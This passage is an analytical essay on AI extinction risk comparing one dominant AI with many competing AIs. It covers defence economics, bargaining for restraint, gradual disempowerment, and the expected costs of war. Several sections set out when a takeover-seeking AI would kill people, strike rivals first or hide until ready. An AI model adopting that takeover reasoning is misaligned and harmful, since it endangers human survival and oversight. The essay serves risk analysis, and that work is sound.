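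Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, and that telling people at once that they were infected might reduce it another threefold. A modest boost to people's immune systems would bring the total reduction to about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good enough tools could find every important flaw before releasing a program. People could resist manipulation with help from AIs loyal to them.

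These defences don't have to be perfect, because an already powerful AI has a lot to lose and might be deterred by a high chance that its attack would partly fail. But Buterin's argument requires that the dominant AI doesn't control everyone's local security forces, can't hack all their defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets far ahead of the rest, and calls his own arguments speculative.

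Surviving a first strike is also easier than winning the war that follows. A country with excellent filters might still face a robot army built by much larger economies, and filters wouldn't stop the factories on the prairies. Buterin's argument is a good reason to think friendly AIs could keep people alive somewhere, but a weaker reason to think they could keep the planet habitable.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue more generally, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, that the offense-defense balance can change as both sides spend more. The balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

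They find the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks. A computer system has $N$ unknown flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender separately finds and fixes $D$. The number that the attacker can use is, on average,

$$\min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the attacker always spends nine times as much effort as the defender, as a hostile majority might. If the defender finds 5 flaws, the attacker finds 45 and can use the roughly 43 that the defender missed. If the defender finds 10, the attacker can use 81. But if the defender finds 50, the attacker can use only 50, and once the defender finds all 100, the attacker can use none. With enough investment on both sides, a tenth of the world's resources could protect a system against the other nine tenths.

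This works only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and if covering a point reliably stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they formed a complete barrier. If each missile faces one interceptor that stops it 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and a hundred get through in an attack of a thousand.

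Pollution doesn't meet the conditions either, because a factory's heat doesn't have to get past any defences. To protect the climate by force, the friendly AIs would have to go to the factory and shut it down, which would make them the attackers.

### Policing the whole planet

Suppose an attacker needs $r$ times the defender's power to win, and the majority acts together. The friendly AIs then need a share of $r/(1+r)$ of the world's power to shut down the majority's factories by force, but only $1/(1+r)$ to defend a territory of their own.

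| Spending needed to overcome each unit of defence | Share needed to police everyone else | Share needed to hold a territory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 90% | 10% |
| 3 units | 75% | 25% |
| 1 unit | 50% | 50% |
| A third of a unit | 25% | 75% |
| A ninth of a unit | 10% | 90% |

By an old military rule of thumb, attackers need three times the defenders' strength at the point where they break through. The rule is about single battles, so applying it to whole economies is only an illustration, but it suggests that a minority with 10% of the world economy would be far too weak to police the planet.

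A friendly minority of AIs could keep Earth habitable only if attacking were extraordinarily easy. In that case the majority could destroy the friendly AIs even more easily, so the outcome would depend on who struck first. The defensive technology that Buterin hopes for would help people survive, but similar technology would also protect the polluting majority's factories.

A majority whose members didn't help one another would be less formidable, because the friendly AIs could deal with them one at a time. But if the friendly AIs needed a three-to-one advantage, they could overpower only a rival with less than about 3% of the world's industry.

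Buterin opposes relying on worldwide policing for other reasons. Where no one is dominant, an AI that tried to watch and disarm everybody would alarm the rest, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Stronger defences are a sensible response to weapons, but they can't protect the climate.

### Holding a territory or building shelters

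Defending a territory takes less power, about 25% of the total if a defender can hold off rivals with three times its power. A minority with 10% might manage if its territory was small, because it could concentrate its defenses along a short border, or if its rivals were too busy competing to unite against it. It could preserve farmland and clean water inside the border, but it couldn't keep the territory cool while the rest of the planet heated up, so outdoor life there would eventually die out too.

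Sealed habitats solve that problem, and the friendly minority could power them. If people could farm outdoors until heat made large areas unlivable, growing everyone's food under lamps would by then take less than 0.4% of the world's power. If farmland ran out when the economy was only 40 times its present size, the lamps would take a tenth of the world's power, which is all the minority would have. The friendly AIs would therefore benefit from protecting farmland for as long as possible, even if they expected to lose it eventually.

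Habitats for eight billion people would be too large to hide. The majority might want their land or power supply, or attack them to weaken the friendly AIs. According to notes from Redwood Research, industry might kill people who were only mildly in the way, or take the whole Earth apart for materials. A shelter could survive Earth's dismantling only if its owners could move it. A territory with sealed habitats is still probably the best a minority could achieve by force. It could prevent extinction, but most of the planet would be lost.

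### Deterring polluters

The friendly AIs could also threaten to damage any AI that broke a limit on pollution. This takes less power than conquest, because the damage only has to outweigh what the polluter would gain.

Suppose ten AIs, one of them friendly, each own 10% of the world's industry, and all are supposed to pause building for a month. An AI that secretly kept building would end up with about 5% more industry than if it had paused. To deter it, the friendly AI must be able to destroy slightly more than that gain, or about 0.5% of the world's industry. If destroying one unit of industry uses up three of the friendly AI's own, the punishment would use up about 1.6% of the world's industry, and the friendly AI could do this about six times.

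But the friendly AI couldn't start the pause by force. Each of the nine others would lose about 5% by pausing while the rest kept racing. To make racing worse than pausing for all nine, the friendly AI would have to be able to destroy 4.5% of the world's industry. That would take 13.5% of the world's industry, more than it has. A minority could therefore help enforce a limit that most AIs already respected, but it would struggle to impose a new one.

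A friendly AI may also find it hard to make its threats believable. Carrying them out could start a war that killed the people it was trying to protect, and its rivals could threaten those people in return.

Preparing to fight also uses up resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons can then keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. If defence is very easy, AIs will probably leave one another alone, but a friendly minority, or anyone else, will be unable to punish a polluter.

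### Buying restraint

Trade could require far less power than any of this. If the other AIs are patient, a month's pause loses them about 17 trillionths of what they could eventually own. A friendly minority with 10% of the total could compensate them by promising about 150 trillionths of its own future holdings. A minority willing to give up a thousandth of its holdings would need to own only about 17 billionths of the total. If force requires a three-to-one advantage, imposing the same pause that way would take 75% of the total.

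A friendly minority would have to give up far more if the other AIs are impatient. The table shows the share of its holdings that a 10% minority would have to give up for a month's pause, which might be long enough to shelter everyone, and for a three-year pause, which is Greenblatt's upper estimate of the delay from leaving Earth intact.

| How much the majority discounts the future | Price of a month's pause | Price of a three-year delay |
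|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 150 trillionths | about 5 billionths |
| 1% a year | 0.75% | 27% |
| 10% a year | 7.5% | more than twice what it owns |

These are the smallest amounts the majority would accept, but the minority could offer a patient majority far more. For a month's pause, it could offer a million times the minimum and still give up less than 0.02% of its holdings.

The majority might decide to seize those holdings instead. Suppose it would gain 10% of all resources by conquering the minority but lose 8% in the fighting. Its net gain would be 2%, so the friendly AIs could keep the peace by handing over slightly more than that, and they would still have almost 8% left to trade for restraint. They would need enough weapons to make a war unprofitable for the majority, but not enough to win it.

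Both sides would also have to keep their promises. If the friendly AIs gave the others resources up front, the others could take them and start building again. If the friendly AIs promised them distant galaxies later, the others would have to trust that promise for a very long time. Impatient AIs would want factories or computers immediately, and giving those away would slow the friendly AIs' growth.

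Paying for restraint could also encourage extortion. An AI might build a polluting factory it had no use for, or threaten to, because it expected to be paid to stop. The friendly AIs could refuse to pay for threats made only to get money, but they would have to distinguish those threats from ordinary industrial plans. And the AIs that Carlsmith calls locusts might refuse any payment.

### Buying a majority

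The friendly AIs wouldn't have to win over everyone. If they held 10% of the world's power, they could pay AIs that held another 65% to join them. This coalition would have 75% of the power, enough to impose limits on the rest by force even if that required a three-to-one advantage. Most countries similarly ban some kinds of pollution without the consent of every polluter. The coalition could also restrain AIs that refused payment, as long as they held no more than a quarter of the power.

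A coalition of that size would also have more time to find the remaining polluters and shut them down. If all its members stopped growing, outsiders with 25% of the world's industry would need two years to produce as much waste heat as all the AIs together had been producing.

Indifferent AIs might join for a small payment, because a limit that binds everybody preserves their positions relative to their competitors. But once they had disarmed the outsiders, they would hold almost 90% of the remaining power and might decide they no longer needed the friendly AIs or their money. The agreement would have to bind the indifferent AIs before enforcement began.

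## How the answer depends on whom the AIs serve

AIs that controlled the planet and were indifferent to humans would have little reason to keep a promise to leave its air breathable. If the AIs had human owners, the owners would have a strong reason to enforce that promise, because they would need the air themselves. An AI may therefore protect Earth because its owners tell it to, whatever its own values.

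Keeping Earth habitable takes somebody who wants it, somebody who can pay for it, and somebody who can make everyone else comply.

| Whom the AIs serve | How many AIs | Who wants Earth habitable | Who can pay | Who can enforce it | Risk of side-effect extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | One | The AI, if it cares at all | The AI, easily | The AI | Depends on its values |
| Themselves | Many | Perhaps a minority | Each AI, but it falls behind if it pays alone | A large majority, or all of them by agreement | High if they race |
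| One person or a small group | One | The rulers, while they live here | The rulers, easily | The rulers | Low |
| Many people or states | One | Nearly everyone | A shared government, easily | A shared government | Low |
| Many people or states | Many | Nearly all the owners | Each owner, but with some loss to rivals | The leading states, if they agree | Disputed |

The last column gives rough judgements. Several AIs that all obey the same ruler count as one.

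### AIs that serve themselves

If AIs pursue their own goals, the only powerful actors that might want Earth to stay habitable are AIs that happen to care about people. A single dominant AI that cared even slightly could keep it habitable and give up almost nothing. Competing AIs that cared might lose too much to their rivals by doing the same, and if only a minority cared, they probably couldn't make the others go along.

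People could also try to bargain for their survival. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. In the model, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares enough about them or they have leverage over it, either because it needs something they supply or because they can seriously damage it.

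Suppose the AI neither cares about humans nor needs them, but has made resources $s$ times as productive in human hands. Humans then need a share of $1/s$ to live as well as before, and the AI will accept that only if

$$\frac{1}{s} < \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the fraction of its output that humans could destroy if the bargaining failed. If resources became ten times as productive, humans would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. The more an AI produces, the smaller the fraction that any given attack destroys, so Mohseni expects this leverage to fade as AI improves.

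Keeping people alive takes much less than giving them a pre-AI standard of living. An indifferent AI would give up a billionth of its resources for human survival if people could otherwise destroy slightly more than a billionth of its output. People may lack even that much leverage over a single dominant AI, since no other party can effectively oppose it. Competing AIs are easier to hurt, because their rivals would exploit any damage, but they also have more to lose by helping people. For example, an AI that would lose 3% of its resources by pausing for a month while its rivals continued would pause only if people could threaten a larger loss.

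### One AI with a human ruler

Suppose that one dominant AI reliably obeys one person, who becomes the ruler. The ruler and the ruler's family and friends need Earth's air, water and food. Because no rival can break the limits the ruler sets, the ruler can keep the planet habitable by delaying some industry for perhaps three years. The delay would put about ten distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but the ruler would probably never have visited them.

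Even a selfish ruler would want to survive, and an obedient AI would presumably give warning years before industry overheated the planet. Extinction as a side effect would require a ruler who ignored the warning, or an AI that was less obedient than it seemed. The risk is similarly low if the AI serves a small group or an elected government, as long as the people in charge don't split into rival camps with their own AIs.

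This protection weakens if the ruler can leave Earth. Someone who lives in a space habitat, or as an upload, no longer needs the planet's air. Everyone else's survival then depends on whether the ruler cares about them, much as it would with a misaligned AI. A human ruler is probably more likely to care, because Christiano's evidence that intelligent minds tend to be slightly kind comes from humans. Even if everyone else died, humanity technically wouldn't be extinct while the ruler was alive.

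Some people might not mind if humanity died out. In the 2024 essay that gave the 35% and 50% estimates, Critch reported meeting a surprising number of people who seemed willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He put the share among AI developers at more than 1%, and perhaps as high as 10%. Some thought humanity deserved to end, and others saw AIs as its children. His impression comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, and accepting extinction in conversation is very different from ordering it. Still, his report is a reason not to treat the risk under a human ruler as zero.

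An obedient AI makes extinction unlikely, but it doesn't make mass death as unlikely, because the ruler it obeys could choose to save only a few people. If a few thousand lived comfortably under domes while industry ruined everything outside, the human species would survive, but about eight billion people would die. A very small group might die out within 300 years, though an AI with advanced medicine could probably prevent that.

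Tyranny is a separate danger from extinction as a side effect, because any killing would be deliberate and a world under a tyrant still contains people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with loyal machines would not need them, and could oppress everyone for as long as the machines lasted, or murder whole populations. This is a strong reason to oppose giving anyone such power.

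### Many AIs with human owners

If many AIs each obey a different person, company or state, nearly all of them serve owners who want to stay alive. These owners would give up far more to survive than an AI with only slight concern for humans would give up to save them. An owner who would otherwise die would accept the 3% loss from pausing alone for a month, and even much larger losses.

However, one owner pausing doesn't protect the air. A factory's owners collect all the profit but suffer only a small part of the harm from its pollution. As one commenter on Critch's Production Web essay noted, a company can raise its share price while poisoning its own shareholders. An AI that follows its owner's orders does nothing about this unless the owners agree on a common limit.

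In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch puts the probability of extinction from "multi-polar interaction-level effects" at about 50%. This extinction would come some years after people had built AGI systems that were each safe on their own, in the sense that they obeyed their creators and users. Critch puts the probability of extinction from an out-of-control singleton lower, at 15–25%, and humanity's overall chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%.

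These estimates have changed a good deal over time.

| When Critch gave the estimate | Extinction through many AIs | Extinction through one AI or an early loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| In the discussion of the 2021 essay | at least 10% | at most about 3% |
| May 2023 | about 50% | 15–25% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |

The rows don't measure quite the same things. The 2021 figures are for this century, and the first is for a race between cultures that gradually give up control of their technology. The 2024 figure of 35% is for losing control of one of the first AGIs, which wouldn't necessarily become a singleton. Still, Critch has always thought many AIs were a more likely cause of extinction than one, though the ratio between his estimates has fallen from more than 3:1 to less than 1.5:1. None of the figures comes from a model, and they don't measure how likely extinction is once either kind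 of world exists.

### Are firms that kill their shareholders misaligned?

Critch's case for the danger depends on how AIs could gradually become less obedient. In the discussion of the 2021 essay, Critch describes a company whose board has put an AI in charge. At first the AI checks regularly with the board that it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law.

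Christiano replied that a firm that knowingly lets its shareholders die is misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI that served its shareholders could compete just as hard, reinvest nearly everything it earned, and still hand over resources when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its shareholders as the firms in the story work to secure electricity. It would also tell the board where things were heading. He therefore thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that its AIs were misaligned, and that the best remedy was to align each AI with its owner.

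Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that even tiny flaws compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Each board accepts a little less alignment to keep up with the others. The AIs may also find it easier to make deals about simple goals, such as higher production, than about complicated ones, such as protecting what humans value.

Critch was willing to call such firms misaligned, but still disagreed with Christiano about what researchers should work on. He thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements, because technology companies already have commercial reasons to make their AIs obey. Christiano doubted that these incentives would be enough, because customers may be satisfied with AIs that only appear to serve them well.

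Christiano and Critch disagree partly about words. If a board orders its AI to stop asking questions and everyone dies, Christiano would blame the AI for letting it happen, and Critch would blame the race that led to the order. They also disagree about how much an owner loses by looking after people. Christiano estimated that an owner who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would see their share of wealth fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the share would fall by only about a third. Either way, it would fall too slowly to force anyone to give up food or air.

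Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values could be larger early on. One culture might develop a subculture devoted to efficiency, gain an edge over its rivals, and push them to do the same. Each step would be too small to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would beat people who cared about human welfare but invested just as patiently. Critch replied that the second group would often invest in the first group's companies or copy them. Christiano still didn't see what had initially put those companies ahead, and the exchange ended without agreement.

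Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in to stop an uncontrolled race. He pointed out that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and said that honest AI advisers would tell leaders that such a race would kill them too. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about 40% of the world's output and a larger share of its AI and computing, so fairly few parties would have to agree. But he accepted that this would change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers, and that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice.

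Climate change is a counterexample, since governments have had good scientific advice for decades and have still done too little. Shulman thinks avoiding extinction would be more like avoiding nuclear war, because leaders would be saving their own lives. If industry doubled every year, heat would make large areas unlivable in about a decade. Leaders would have little time to negotiate, but most could expect to live long enough to suffer the consequences.

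Critch is right that obedient AIs don't guarantee an agreement. But a 50% probability seems high if the owners have honest advisers, several years' warning and a strong wish to live. The estimate is easier to defend if many owners don't care about human survival, or if their AIs are less obedient than they appear.

### When owners can no longer insist

Owners may want Earth to stay habitable but lose the power to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people mainly because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs do all this work better, people may still vote and buy things, but their votes and purchases will have lost much of what gave them influence.

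States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to those citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. Redistributing that money would help people, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which would make the change hard to reverse.

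Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, and businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction even if no AI seeks power and each AI is aligned with its developer's intentions. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not estimate its probability.

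Competition drives much of the gradual disempowerment in this account. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind, as do states that rely on human soldiers and officials. A single dominant government would face less of this pressure, though it would need its citizens just as little. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen under one power or several, but the economic route from there to extinction is more likely when several powers compete for the same land and energy.

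The researcher Tom Davidson makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. When wages disappear, income goes to the machines' owners, who by default are human. Aligned AIs could invest for them, and if AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who control the leading states and AI companies would probably keep theirs. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

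In reply to fears of an AI oligarchy, the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly notes that governments could tax companies run by AIs, and that humans would still vote and make the rules.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxation both depend on the state, so the outcome depends on whether the state keeps serving people. People can also keep formal power while losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it.

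Another commenter objected that kings lost their power by force. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. The comparison is also too reassuring in one respect. A powerless king is in no danger of suffocating, because the people who really run Britain need the same air he does, but AIs that ran a country for an institution's benefit wouldn't need air.

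Davidson's objection is strong for extinction in particular, because humanity survives if a few people keep control. But those people might not protect everyone else. Davidson suggests that, at worst, leaders could wait in a bunker or be scanned and uploaded while the competition continued outside, then take control of what their AIs had won. This option makes extinction less likely, but it makes mass death more likely because owners who have it have less reason to stop the race.

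AIs might not stay obedient either. Mohseni shows that if AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones, for instance by retiring them or refusing to buy from them. A sole ruler could do this to all AIs, but rival owners might each be tempted to overlook a little disobedience from an AI that was making them rich. If enough of them did, the AIs would end up serving themselves, which is the most dangerous case for a world with many AIs.

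### Obedient AIs as weapons

Owners could also use obedient AIs to attack one another, as Seth Herd, who works on alignment, warns in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because their makers like power and because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. Unless someone stops others from building them, AGIs that can improve themselves will spread to more and more owners.

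Any owner could then tell an AGI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent, and attack when ready. Whoever did this first would probably win, so even peaceful owners would have a reason to act first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where the players have no chance to build trust or punish a betrayal. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

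The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering such an attack, independently of the others. With nine owners, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is about 9%. With 200 owners, it is about 86%. Herd thinks people could survive for a while if a handful of governments held all the AGIs, but not indefinitely.

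An attack would not necessarily kill everyone. Most attackers would want to survive and have something left to rule, and Herd expects them to use no more violence than they need. A successful attack would usually leave one person or group in charge of one dominant AI, which carries a high risk of tyranny but a low risk of extinction as a side effect. Extinction would require an attacker who didn't care about surviving, a serious miscalculation, or a war that neither side won quickly.

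Herd's argument also depends on attack being easier than defence, and on owners being able to prepare in secret. If the great powers could detect and destroy hidden factories, as Shulman's argument implies, a small owner would have little chance. Herd hopes that the first governments to control AGIs will see the danger, ban further AGIs, enforce the ban together, and share the benefits widely. This would leave several owners without an open race between them. But Herd knows of no strategy that would keep the peace among them permanently, though the AIs themselves might find one.

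## Deaths on the way to either world

Comparing the two worlds only after they are established leaves out how each one comes about and whether it lasts. A single dominant AI has to come to power, possibly against resistance from people or other AIs, while many AIs have to stay at peace for as long as their world exists. A violent takeover or a war between AIs could kill billions of people long before industry overheated the planet.

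Some of these deaths would be deliberate, such as those of people an AI kills to take power, so they wouldn't count as side-effect extinction even if nobody survived. Anyone choosing between the two worlds should still count them, along with the deaths of bystanders in a war between AIs.

### Killing to take power

Ryan Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, thinks an AI takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would be less sure of winning while they could still sabotage its factories or build a rival AI. An overwhelmingly powerful AI could prevent both without hurting many people.

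Slight concern for humans would rarely stop this kind of killing. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 90% to 95%. By sparing them, it would give up about 5% of everything it could expect to own, which is about three billion times what a secure AI would lose from a month's delay. An AI willing to give up just a billionth of its resources to spare people would do so only if it was almost certain to win anyway.

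A very weak AI has a different reason for restraint, because it still needs people to run power stations and repair machines. The most dangerous period is probably in between, when an AI can manage without people but can't yet ignore them.

Greenblatt thinks that after a takeover, an AI with most but not all of the power might exterminate most of the remaining people to improve its chances of keeping that power. Failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many people. Measures that only delayed a takeover might still prevent some of those deaths.

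But killing people can also make a takeover harder. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might want to keep its human allies for a while. In the version of *AI 2027* where everyone dies, the AI kills people only at the end, when doing so hardly affects its chances of taking over. Killing them earlier would have provoked a stronger response, and the AI was steadily gaining power anyway.

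Critics in the discussion of the Redwood Research notes replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and that a massacre can bring sanctions that stop them from selling their country's minerals. An AI with its own robots would need neither subjects nor customers. That is a good objection once the AI has the robots. Before then, an AI that can wait has good reason not to alarm anyone, but an AI with rivals may not be able to wait.

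### The leader and the laggard

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AIs, a leader and a laggard that starts developing later. An attack permanently disables a rival that hasn't yet prepared a defence. The outcome depends on the laggard's delay in starting ($L$), the time needed to plan and carry out an attack ($A$), and the time needed to prepare a defence ($D$).

$$\begin{aligned} \text{the leader's attack succeeds if} &\quad A < L + D \\ \text{the laggard's attack succeeds if} &\quad A + L < D \end{aligned}$$

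The first condition applies if the laggard spends its time preparing a defence, and the second applies if the leader does. Each AI also needs time to develop before it can attack or defend, but in the model this time is the same for both, so it cancels out.

In one of their examples, if time is measured in days, the lag is 51 days, an attack takes 100 and a defence takes 50. The leader strikes on day 100, one day before the laggard's defence is ready, and becomes the only AI left. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the laggard's defence is ready on day 126, before the attack on day 150, and several AIs survive.

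Whether the leader attacks also depends on what it would gain or lose. If $p$ is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

$$p > \frac{N - F}{V - F}$$

where $V$ is the value it places on victory, $N$ the value of not attacking and $F$ the value of a failed attack. If the leader in the example values victory at 100, peace at 50 and failure at 40, it will attack if it sees more than a 17% chance of winning. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above 50%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty.

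In this very simple model, both AIs know who is ahead, a completed defence always works, and the two sides can't bargain. The model doesn't estimate how many people die. An AI with a large lead might win quickly by disabling computers and kill hardly anyone, whereas two evenly matched AIs might fight for years with people caught in between. So the large lead that gives one AI all the power may also make the fight less deadly.

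### The temptation to strike while ahead

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines why two sides might fail to agree on one. The paper covers war between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. Much of the argument also applies to war between rival AIs.

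One obstacle is that the balance of power may be changing. Suppose the leader would have an 80% chance of winning everything in a war today but only a 50% chance next year, and that each side would lose 10% of the total by fighting. The leader can expect 70% if it attacks now. If the leader waits, the laggard will be able to expect 40% from a war, so it will refuse to leave the leader more than 60%. The laggard would promise the leader 75% today, since it can expect only 10% from a war now, but next year it would have good reason to break the promise. Unless they can make a binding agreement, the leader does better by attacking now.

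The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common in a war between humans and AIs, because people find AI capabilities hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. AIs might judge one another more accurately, but each would have a reason to hide its weaknesses.

Human armies at war can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities, because both sides have cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so such a bargain would be hard to reach. It would be even harder in a war between AIs if neither side cared about people. If the AIs served human owners, both sides would at least have populations to protect.

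### The flash war

A war could also begin when no one wants it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a short story called "Flash War". Two countries, each hoping to deter the other from attacking, build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons and set them to respond to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

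In a second version, people watch the systems' reports and decide whether to retaliate. Their governments have publicly ordered them to respond with full force, so a faulty report has the same result. Critch therefore thinks keeping humans in charge of the final step doesn't remove the danger. More reliable detectors would help, but the countries also distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis.

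The story depends on both countries choosing all-out retaliation. A limited response, or a delay while someone checked the report, would give people time to find the fault, though it might also deter attacks less. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker so that fewer AIs will attempt them, but the threats that discourage a deliberate attack can also turn a false alarm into a catastrophe.

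Critch and Tsimerman describe a more gradual route. Drones replace soldiers, and leaders program them to respond automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. Leaders make these rules stricter to look tough in negotiations. One small violation then triggers a response that crosses another line, which triggers a further response. Leaders who try to back down look weak to their own voters. The machines keep fighting as people die, until almost no one is left.

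Critch thinks a flash war might be more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, because slower wars give people more chances to make peace. But even a slow war could kill everyone if each side reluctantly kept building robots to hunt the other side's citizens.

Peace among many AIs also has to last. If the chance of a catastrophic war is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one is about 3% over 30 years and 26% over 300. At 1% a year, the figures are 26% and 95%. A single dominant AI may kill a great many people on its way to power, but once it is secure, it has no rivals left to fight.

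### More AIs, more possible attackers

Having many AIs makes it more likely that at least one would gain from mass death. Greenblatt argues that because rogue AIs would be in different situations, this is true even if most of them wouldn't benefit.

One critic in the Redwood Research discussion thought the number of AIs hardly mattered, because almost any misaligned AI would benefit from killing people unless it was too powerful to worry about them. Greenblatt agreed that the number would make little difference if that were true. The number matters most if only some AIs would benefit from killing people.

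Rivals could also make each AI more reckless. Another commenter pointed out that a risky plan looks more attractive to an AI if some other AI might strike first.

An AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat all its rivals. If it had an 80% chance of beating each of nine others, independently, its chance of beating them all would be only 13%. It might also face retaliation from several of them if it failed. Having more AIs may therefore make trying to defeat them all less attractive. But an attack could kill billions of people even if it didn't defeat every rival.

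### Why some people might survive

A war that killed most people might still leave some alive. In the Redwood Research discussion, Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear war would kill well under half of humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes a project on how an AI might cause extinction. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered.

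A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To kill everyone, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary machinery, conceal its plans, get people to help it, and keep running after society collapsed. It would then have to pursue the survivors. Vermeer's team found that none of the scenarios they studied could happen by accident.

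This is a good reason to doubt that a flash war would kill everyone, as it does in Critch's story. An AI that killed people only to secure its power would also gain less and less by continuing, because the last survivors would be the hardest to find and probably the least able to threaten it.

But being scattered protects people from weapons much better than it protects them from a ruined climate. Vermeer's team studied known threats, not an AI economy hundreds of times larger than today's economy. The waste heat from such an economy would reach survivors wherever they hid, and a war would leave people less able to resist it. However, a few million survivors would need far fewer shelters than eight billion people, so an AI that cared slightly about them could protect them with less delay.

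### Counting each death once

A comparison of the two final worlds should count a war's deaths only against the world the war leads to. If one AI wins and becomes dominant, the deaths count against dominance by one AI, and not also against having many AIs. They count against the multipolar world only if the war leaves several AIs in power.

A single catastrophe can also fit more than one of Critch and Tsimerman's categories, so they suggest putting each scenario in the first category that fits it. Greenblatt estimates deaths from the takeover itself only for cases in which industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Either method works if everyone applies it consistently.

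In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two AIs announce that they are in charge, and a world war breaks out between the people who accept them and the people who don't. The AIs' side wins, and the survivors live pleasantly for a time. Once the AIs no longer need people, they use them and the rest of the biosphere for materials and fuel. If the two AIs rule as one, the war deaths count as deaths on the way to a world with one dominant AI, and the later deaths count as deaths in that world.

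The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 100 futures that all start with several AIs.

| What happens | Futures | Everyone dies in the war | Everyone dies later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major war | 70 | – | 14 |
| War that leaves several AIs | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| War that leaves one AI | 20 | 2 | 6 |

Humanity dies out in 25 of these futures. Two of the three wartime extinctions are also among the eight in the bottom row, so blaming all the wartime extinctions on having many AIs and all the bottom-row extinctions on having one would count those two twice and give a total of 27.

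Adding probabilities can cause the same mistake. If $t$ is the chance that everyone dies on the way to a world, and $e$ is the chance that everyone dies in that world if some people survive the journey, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = t + (1-t)\,e$$

In the bottom row, $t$ is 2 out of 20, or 10%, and $e$ is 6 out of the remaining 18, or 33%. The total risk is 40%, not the 43% that comes from adding them.
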